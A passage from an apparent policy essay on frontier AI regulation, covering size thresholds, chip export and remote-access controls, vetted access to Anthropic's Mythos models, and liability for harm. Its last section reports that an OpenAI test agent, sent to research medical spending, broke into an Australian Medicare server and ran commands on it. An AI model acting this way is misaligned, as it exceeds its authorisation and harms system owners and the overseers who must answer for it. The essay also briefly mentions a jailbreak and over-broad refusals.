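| Federal FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Two higher tiers, based on AI spending and revenue | A bill in the House, under revision |

The federal bill could weaken the state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she has not published the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress.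 The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In Utah, a bill with the same two thresholds failed in the state senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its author plans to try again.

### The case for regulating developers

President Biden's administration introduced the 10^26 figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model had reached it. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for it and cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 models will exceed it by 2030. Still, Bullock and colleagues point out that developers can measure compute and estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether a law will apply to them. But compute is an indirect measure of capability, which is itself an indirect measure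 of danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would apply the strictest rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, regardless of any one model's properties.

They argue, in part, that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more time. That extra computing happens after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Even GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train by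 Epoch AI's estimate, so it would not have counted as a frontier model in California.

Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing that generated synthetic training data, or a failed run that it restarted from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all the computing that serves those customers might count as training. If a developer uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, it is unclear whether a new model with that design should also be covered. A legislature could answer each question, but states might answer differently, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just below the threshold.

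Legislators could base a rule on whether a model shows dangerous abilities instead of on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that researchers still disagree about how to recognise such abilities, which may first appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Such a rule would also give developers a reason not to look for them, though this matters less if a government institute or independent auditor can test the model too.

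Other risks come from how a company operates rather than from a model's properties. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method, which a foreign government could steal and use to build a strong model of its own. The company might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent this. Risks can also come from combinations of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge.

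They also argue that companies change more slowly than models. American law regulates many financial firms by their size, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a sound product risky. It regulates medicines one at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking. A regulator that oversees the company can ask for regular reports on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies, without having to decide when an updated model has become a new one.

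One sample rule would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on compute.

At current prices, this line and the 10^26 FLOP threshold would cover similar developers. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research compute could spend about $96 million to $226 million of it on final training runs, if those runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of the total, as at OpenAI and MiniMax. At $225 million for 10^26 FLOP, that would pay for one run of between 4 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

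As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed compute threshold, including some far behind the leaders. A fixed spending threshold will continue to single out rich companies, but developers below it will be able to build stronger models. If the price of an operation halves, a developer that spends just under $1 billion can train a model with twice the compute.

California's SB 53 already contains much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. A large developer's risk plan must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models. They describe a law of this kind, with a model-based test and duties that cover the whole company, as a sensible intermediate step. But because the entry test is still model-based, a company that spent $5 billion a year on dozens of models, each just below 10^26 FLOP, would have no duties under the law as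 a frontier developer.

### Splitting a company to stay below the line

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic in other fields. Courts can look behind a company to its owners, bankruptcy judges can treat related companies as one, and banking regulators examine who controls whom. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such a scheme to be easy to notice, since only a handful of companies could plausibly cross the threshold.

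Their sample wording doesn't mention related companies, but the state laws in California, New York and Illinois count the revenue of every affiliate. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The FRONTIER Act's tiers also count affiliates. This covers a company that puts its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no income. If the hedge fund High-Flyer controls DeepSeek, the fund's revenue would count towards DeepSeek's.

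Control is harder to establish when one company only funds another's work. An investor could supply most of a startup's money and computing power while holding a minority of the votes. The startup might not exist without that support, but the investor's revenue would probably not count under the state laws, because their size test is based on ownership.

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to disclose their owners, which should help regulators spot such arrangements. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years. A listed company only has to name owners of 50% or more, so a government with a 30% stake would not have to be named. The disclosure duty applies only to developers that qualify as large, so it doesn't help a regulator find a company that has split itself up to look small.

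### Three developers

Three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each sell one recent model in both California and the European Union. Alder is an established company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, and it trained its model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Birch is a startup that used the same amount of compute but has only $20 million in revenue, and its investors pay for nearly everything. Cedar has ten people and used 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on answers from another developer's model. Cedar's model performs nearly as well as the other two.

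Alder's and Birch's training runs each cost about $450 million, and Cedar's cost about $2.25 billion. If Birch's final run took 22.6% of its research compute spending, as MiniMax's did, Birch spent about $2 billion on research compute. Spread evenly over two years, that is almost exactly $1 billion a year, and adding salaries would put the total over the Carnegie threshold.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
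|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $20 million | $5 million |
| Yearly research spending | $5 billion | Just over $1 billion | $10 million |
| California SB 53 | All duties | Basic duties, without the civil penalties | No duties |
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | Presumption of systemic risk | No presumption, but the Commission could designate it |
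| Carnegie trigger | Covered | Covered, narrowly | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Highest tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |

All of these rules apply to Alder. It could try to rebut the EU presumption, but it would have to show that its model is weaker than the leading ones.

Birch is exempt from the stricter part of California's SB 53 because the law's revenue test counts sales, and Birch is funded by investment. It must describe its model and report incidents, but it needs no risk plan, and the state can't fine it under SB 53 for failing to report. Its employees could still sue if it punished them for reporting a danger. New York and Illinois would treat it much the same way. June's federal draft would not have covered Birch, because its revenue is below $50 million.

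The revenue test also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If Birch released the world's strongest model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion from it that year, California would not treat Birch as a large developer until January 2028. By then, at the current pace, even open-weight developers would probably have matched that model. The Carnegie trigger avoids this delay by counting planned spending, although a regulator would have to learn of the plans from the company.

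Cedar triggers none of the automatic tests. Its model used 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. Cedar would probably have to meet the lighter EU duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documentation. The Commission could designate its model as a systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice that a ten-person company had nearly caught up with Alder. The original RAISE Act was the only one of these laws to mention distilled models, and New York removed that part.

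Real models come close to Cedar's position. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, was one. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining compute at six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. For Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, that gives

6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This figure leaves out reinforcement learning, but even tripled it would be below the EU's line. Z.ai is a much larger company than Cedar, yet the roughly $440 million it spent on research in 2025 is also less than half of the Carnegie figure. It might reach the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which adds up three years of spending, because three years at that rate would come to about $1.3 billion.

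Cedar may be less dangerous than its test scores suggest. Distillation can pass on a stronger model's answers without all of its ability, as may have happened with Kimi K3. If Cedar had learned from Alder's model, a regulator could also reduce the risk from Cedar by requiring Alder to watch for customers who collect answers on a large scale. That would do little if Cedar had used a downloaded open-weight model instead.

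The five hobbyists with their fine-tuned model also fall outside these rules, and would even if the original developer had used more than 10^26 FLOP. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing on the model. The hobbyists themselves used about 10^22 FLOP, which is also far below the EU's threshold for modifiers.

### Small companies and large harms

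The California legislature recognized the danger that Cedar illustrates. It declared in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their proposal has the same weakness. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they write, "we do not have any very good answer" to the risk from developers behind the frontier.

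They say that if only a manageable number of smaller firms built dangerous systems, a legislature could write a separate entity-based rule for them. If dangerous models were everywhere, a government might restrict who could own or use them, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They think the strongest case is for investing in the protection of power grids and other essential systems, partly with the best available AI. They still want special rules for the largest developers, because some dangers would appear first in the strongest models. That is a good reason to regulate Alder, but regulating Alder would not make Cedar's model any less dangerous.

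The usual reason to exempt small firms is that many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a risk plan, safety tests and an audit cost $3 million a year. That is 0.03% of Alder's revenue, 15% of Birch's and 60% of Cedar's. Rules that cost so much could leave the market to a few large companies. Revenue is a misleading measure for Birch, however, because $3 million is only about 0.3% of its yearly research spending. Birch can afford the same duties as Alder with little effect on its investors.

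Spending is therefore a better measure than revenue of what a developer can afford, but neither measures how much good a safety duty would do. A duty that costs $3 million is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points, whether the developer earns $10 billion or nothing. Revenue is relevant to the harm only as a sign of how many people use a model. A fault in a service with a hundred million users will hurt more people than the same fault in an obscure one. But one determined user may be enough to turn a model into a weapon, even if the model comes from a small company.

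Even though Cedar cannot pay to have its model tested, a government institute could test it at public expense. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering the states' AI laws, and a legislature could extend the charge to cover tests of smaller developers' models. Nearly every developer could also afford some duties, such as reporting a serious accident. Yet SB 53 would not require Cedar to report one, because that duty covers only frontier developers and their frontier models.

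Finding Cedar among the thousands of small developers whose models are harmless is harder. Testing them all would take more experts than any regulator has, and Ball and Ramakrishnan reasonably worry about spreading those experts too thinly. Maldonado suggests that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it as the technology changes. An inexpensive first test could identify small developers' models that come close to the leading models in hacking or biology, and only those would need closer study.

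Bullock and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to write something similar into law. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing to be expected to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. Because of the second test, the bill would have covered more small developers' models as training became more efficient, possibly including Cedar's. After complaints that this would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test and required instead that training also cost more than $100 million. The amended bill would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper, keeping small developers out.

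Industry groups also argue that small businesses suffer most when states have different rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made this point at a conference on 1 December. The argument has some merit for laws on chatbots or age checks, which can affect companies of any size. It has little for the three frontier laws, because developers below 10^26 FLOP have no obligations under any of them and the laws use almost identical definitions.

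### Projects run by governments

The laws also leave out many of the largest actors. New York and Illinois impose duties on a "person", which they define as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation, so a government laboratory that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP would not be a frontier developer in either state. SB 53 doesn't define "person", so it is less clear whether it covers government laboratories, but a state has little power to regulate the federal government anyway.

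All three laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the Pentagon pays a private laboratory to build a model, the laboratory is still a frontier developer, but its public risk plan may omit the model's most dangerous intended use. A developer may also redact published documents to protect national security.

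New York exempts the Empire AI consortium, a public project that provides computing to researchers, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. These exemptions have little effect now because almost no university could pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. They would matter more if a company could do its most expensive training at an exempt university, though the university exemption covers only academic research.

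Under the EU AI Act, a public authority that counts as a provider has the same duties as a company. But Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it would no longer apply if a ministry later used a military system for ordinary policing.

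The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer covers entities that operate in interstate or foreign commerce, so it would probably exclude a military laboratory that sells nothing. The Carnegie trigger refers to any "individual or entity", but Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss only businesses.

These gaps have practical reasons. A fine of $1 million would mean little to an army, and publishing its risk plans might help its enemies. Legislatures can control their own government's projects through budgets, confidential hearings and inspectors, and can try to restrain foreign ones through treaties. But those controls don't start automatically when a project passes a size threshold. A model that would bring a company under all of California's duties can stay inside a ministry without triggering any of them, even if the ministry has more computing power than the company and intends to use the model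 in war.

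## Who may use chips, computing services and strong models

A size threshold applies only once a developer is large or has planned a great deal of computing. Suppliers can act earlier by refusing to sell chips, rent out computing or give model access to customers they don't trust. Many suppliers must now identify their customers, and whether they serve a customer often depends more on where its owners are than on what it plans to do.

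### Licences for chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. That May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally replace it until 19 November 2026. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that data centres meanwhile multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power remotely.

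An exporter now has to apply several tests to each sale.

| What the test looks at | When the exporter needs a licence | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The chips are going to one of about 45 countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil | In force, with exemptions |
| Headquarters | The buyer or its ultimate parent has its head office in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia | In force worldwide |
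| Name | The buyer is on the Entity List, a blacklist for which BIS normally refuses licences | In force |
| Ownership | Listed organisations own at least half of a foreign buyer | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Customers | A foreign data centre rents out a large amount of computing to companies that fail the headquarters test | In force since 19 November |

A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rules by having a subsidiary in Dublin buy the chips. BIS confirmed this in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), the guidance cleared up doubts created by the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule.

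The ownership test would extend the blacklist to companies that are not named on it. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the test adds together the stakes of blacklisted companies, so two that owned 30% and 20% of a firm would bring it under the rule. If they owned 30% and 19%, the firm would not be covered, even if they controlled its board, though BIS would expect exporters to look at it more closely.

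The destination test affects many buyers whom nobody suspects. In November BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thought that chips sent there were especially likely to end up in China. A supplier now needs a licence to sell a university in São Paulo a single server with eight advanced chips. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had a general exemption for small orders, but BIS has removed it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes an exemption for buyers with American headquarters, so a supplier selling 10,000 of the same chips to an American cloud company for a data centre in the same city only has to file monthly reports.

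Large Chinese companies have obtained licences. In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case review of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not the company's best. Reuters reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance proposed edits to the conditions that Washington planned to attach to the licences, and Nvidia's lawyer passed on their position. It is unclear whether officials adopted any of the edits, but a laboratory of ten people would be unlikely to get the chance to propose them.

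Government approval of a chip sale doesn't guarantee delivery, and the seller may have its own reasons not to ship. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had ended its AI chip sales to China.

### Customer checks for rented computing

BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out chips in another country, a service in which the customer receives no hardware. The November rule instead regulates what foreign data centres do with American chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote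 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At the 25% utilisation assumed earlier, 750 chips would take 17 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP and nearly seven months to complete one the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The limit would therefore seriously hinder a large Chinese developer that depended on one foreign data centre. But the five hobbyists' fine-tuning took about 10,000 chip-hours, which 750 chips would finish in 13 hours, so a small Chinese company could do the same work without exceeding the limit.

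The rule makes customer checks a condition of buying chips. An exporter must find out whether a foreign data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a forbidden use. The exporter must also consider the customers' customers, since a permitted firm might be training a model for a Chinese one. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

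WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. A court might ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power.

Other customer checks are narrower or remain proposals. The January rule requires Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen their remote users. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November that non-Chinese companies must account for 51% of their business. A 2023 US executive order called for cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

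In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) judges general customer checks feasible in the near term because cloud companies already keep billing records. But the companies don't pool those records, and a customer whom one company turns away can divide the work among several others or go to another country. The November rule adds up the computing at data centres that operate as one networked pool, but a customer who rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected firms might stay below the limit at all of them.

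### Mythos for selected organisations

Developers that keep their weights private can also choose their users. Anthropic's ban on selling access to Claude in China extends to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had selected, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

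The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

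A week later Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many requests. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft took Fable 5 out of the tools its own staff use because the retention policy conflicted with its data rules.

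Fable's safeguards screen requests, while the vetting for Mythos screens users. Safeguards alone work badly in cybersecurity because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing, such as a list of the flaws in a program. Safeguards loose enough to help the defender also help the attacker. Knowing that the request comes from the company that maintains the program would settle most such cases.

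On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic believed that officials were reacting to a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It said that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, that defenders do this every day, and that other public models could do the same. The government's letter gave no details, so the only full account comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order.

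Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A set of American organisations regained access on 26 June, and the general public followed on 1 July. A rule about who may use a model can therefore stop all use if the supplier cannot tell users apart.

Similarly, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Constellation Research concluded that the government had no set process for approving models and advised businesses to consider open models they could own.

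Anthropic has continued to offer two versions since then. It released the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November, and organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use the less restricted one.

### Defenders left outside

The June expansion favoured organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose 150 organisations, but it selects for those with wide reach. A company that writes appointment software for 30 rural clinics would fall far short of that scale, as would a freelance researcher who reports flaws for a living.

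Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The programme then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of that number. Anthropic named its launch partners, nearly all of them very large companies, but described the newcomers only by industry and type.

Small defenders benefit indirectly when a partner repairs a widely used program, because everyone who installs the update is safer, including the 30 clinics. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans code with the company's ordinary public models. But no partner will check the clinics' own appointment software, and the public version of the strongest model may refuse to help. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad.

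Applying may also be harder for a small organisation. When Mythos 5.1 was current, organisations could not sign up for it directly and had to go through their account team at Anthropic, Amazon or Google, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide on the personal website mythos.one. A bank is likely to have an account team, but a freelancer isn't. Vetted defenders could also use a separate verification programme, but they had to prove that they were defenders. A freelancer would need references or published findings to do that, whereas a bank could rely on its name.

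### Openness and the case for known users

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* set out an early version of the dispute over access in 2017, when the leading companies still published much of their research. It treated openness as several separate choices, since a developer may be open about its code, scientific results, data, safety methods, abilities or goals without being open about the others.

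Sharing code lets more people use it at almost no extra cost, and makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom added that poorer users would gain only if they also had the hardware and skill. He most feared that openness would make the race closer. If every developer can see its rivals' methods, nobody has much of a lead, and a developer that pauses for a safety test may lose. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good on both counts, but openness about code and science was much harder to judge.

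Vetted access changes this trade-off. Mythos's partners can use the model without receiving its weights or learning how Anthropic made it, so vetted access helps rival developers much less than publication would. The main danger is that users might attack somebody, and the main drawback is that some honest users are refused. Bostrom's worry about monopoly remains, because a private company decides who gets the benefits.

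Anthropic's argument for starting with known organisations depends on timing. In June it expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If the companies behind the most important software could search it for flaws before then, attackers using the later models would find less to exploit. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, by Anthropic's count. Known organisations are also easier to hold to their promises, because Anthropic can cut off their access and they have reputations and assets to lose.

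Critics can answer that a company's size is weak evidence that it can be trusted. A company with 100,000 employees has far more people who might misuse the model than a firm of three, and an employee who plans to leave may not care about the company's reputation. Early access also gives large partners a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, had Mythos Preview for about nine weeks before smaller competitors could use even the safeguarded version. Over several generations of models, such a lead could decide which security firms survive.

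Another criticism is that the secrecy was partly promotion. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch with OpenAI's 2019 launch of GPT-2, a text generator whose dangers the company publicised. The comparison understates the difference in evidence, because thousands of serious flaws are a much more concrete danger than anything GPT-2 could do. However, a company can still profit from announcing a real danger.

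Vetting is easiest to justify as a temporary measure. Each month that a few large software makers spend fixing their products helps nearly everyone, but the harm to the freelancer grows as rivals and attackers catch up. Safety would be a weak reason for a developer to limit its best model to the same 200 organisations for years, particularly if similar models were on sale elsewhere. Letting small defenders apply, and paying an independent body to check them, would reduce the harm without opening the model to everyone.

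### Fronts that get in and laboratories that don't

How well access rules work depends on how well suppliers know their customers. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba. Companies in Singapore could buy such chips without a licence until last month. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. BIS put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

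If the suspicion is right, Megaspeed was a front that obtained billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the authorities took about two years to blacklist it. If it is wrong, Megaspeed was an ordinary company renting computing to a Chinese customer, and for much of that time it had reason to think this was legal. BIS now says its older rules already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about such past arrangements contestable.

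Nvidia offers software that can show which country a chip is in, and Congress may make such checks compulsory. They would help against smuggling, such as the scheme in which prosecutors say three people linked to the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion of American technology into China. But they would not reveal that someone in Hangzhou was using chips in Singapore. Accounts with AI companies are even easier to disguise, and the distillation campaigns used 24,000 fraudulent ones.

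Wrongly blocking a legitimate customer attracts less attention than supplying one that should have been blocked. The same blacklisting covered Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba unit in Singapore, and Alibaba called its inclusion "erroneous". Alibaba can hire lawyers and has other suppliers, but a small laboratory that a cloud company rejects may never learn why.

Suppose 10,000 organisations apply for a restricted model and 100 of them are fronts. A check that catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants would let in 10 fronts and turn away 495 honest organisations, 85% of all those refused. A stricter check that catches 99% of the fronts but refuses 20% of the honest applicants would let in only one front but turn away 1,980 honest organisations. For each extra front it caught, the stricter check would refuse 165 more honest organisations.

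These numbers are invented, and the stricter check may still be worthwhile if one front could shut down a power grid. But stricter checks may turn away small honest applicants faster than they stop the best-prepared dishonest ones. A new laboratory with a foreign investor, no security staff and two months of accounts looks much more like a front than an established company does. A well-funded front can buy an established company or hire people with respectable careers.

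### Weights that anyone can download

Every access rule relies on someone who can refuse access. Nvidia can decline an order, a cloud company can close an account, and Anthropic can switch off a model for everyone within hours. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can refuse a user or check the user's nationality, and later blacklisting has no effect on existing copies. Users can also retrain the model to answer requests the developer built it to refuse.

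In November, BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exports of advanced models' weights. Even a strict control could not affect weights already on thousands of computers. Restrictions on closed models can also fail to contain their abilities. Anthropic warned in February that if developers distill a closed model and publish the result, the model's abilities spread beyond any one government's control.

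Controls on computing do little to limit who uses a model after its release. Kimi K3 can run on eight chips, a tiny fraction of what a Chinese company may rent abroad without a licence. To stop one person from using a released model, governments would have to require checks on very small orders, which would burden every student and startup that rents a server.

Published models also give defenders without access to Mythos a substitute. The freelancer, like any attacker, can download GLM-5.3, which has roughly the hacking ability that the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. For the owners of important software, the value of early access depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. If a software maker takes three months to fix a flaw that Mythos found, and a hospital installs updates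 every six months, the flaw could stay open there for nine months. Open-weight models may be able to find it during the last two or three of those months.

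## Who answers for harm

Suppliers can't refuse every dangerous user, and sometimes a developer's own model does the damage. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing the agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had told it to research medical spending. The agent turned to the Medicare site after failing to get unpublished data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

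OpenAI later said the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

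The Australian government learned of the breach late. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. American reporting duties like those described earlier would not have helped, because those reports go to American states, not to foreign victims. Australia's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why.

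Once OpenAI had written, nobody needed to trace the agent. OpenAI was its initiator, developer, owner and operator. It was still unclear what Australia could do about it.

### One break-in, three possible makers

A foreign intelligence service or the five hobbyists with their fine-tuned model could have carried out the same intrusion, but Australia's options would have been very different.

| | OpenAI | Foreign intelligence service | Five hobbyists |
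|---|---|---|---|
| How Australia would find out | OpenAI reported it | Probably only through its own investigators or an ally's | Possibly never |
| Australian courts | Can hear a lawsuit or a prosecution | Immunity blocks most claims | Can try the hobbyists if police can bring them to Australia |
| Pressure outside court | Loss of customers and government contracts | Protests, sanctions, a claim before an international court | Very little |
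| Ability to pay | High | High, but payment would be voluntary in practice | Almost none |

A company is the easiest of the three to pursue, but a criminal case against OpenAI would still be difficult. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that a taskforce would examine whether anyone had broken the law and whether to involve the police. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. But hacking offences generally require that someone knew the access was unauthorised, and OpenAI's staff had asked only for figures on medical spending. Australia's Criminal Code gives prosecutors another route, because a court can find that a company had a guilty mind if its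 corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors would want to know what OpenAI's managers understood by June about their agents' tendency to work around obstacles.

To win a negligence lawsuit, Australia would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, for instance by letting an agent without the usual safeguards use the open internet, but not that it had a guilty mind. But courts award damages for losses, and Australia's losses were mostly the cost of investigating and repairing an old website. A company that is lucky in what its agent finds pays little, however careless it was. Regulatory fines can correct for this because they can depend on how careless the company was.

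Courts generally refuse to hear claims against foreign states. Most countries make exceptions for a state's commercial dealings and for some injuries on their own territory, but these exceptions are poorly suited to hacking from abroad. In 2017 an American appeals court rejected the claim of a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia's government had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had taken place outside the United States. One state can sue another at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, but only if both have accepted its authority. Even a state that wins may not be paid. Nicaragua won a case there against the United States in 1986, but the United States did not pay, and Nicaragua withdrew its claim for compensation in 1991.

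A wronged state can also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts against the offending state, such as suspending a trade agreement. These are lawful only if the target actually committed the wrong, so a government that retaliates against the wrong country breaks the law itself. That breach is a legal form of the harm *W* in the earlier rule for acting on uncertain evidence.

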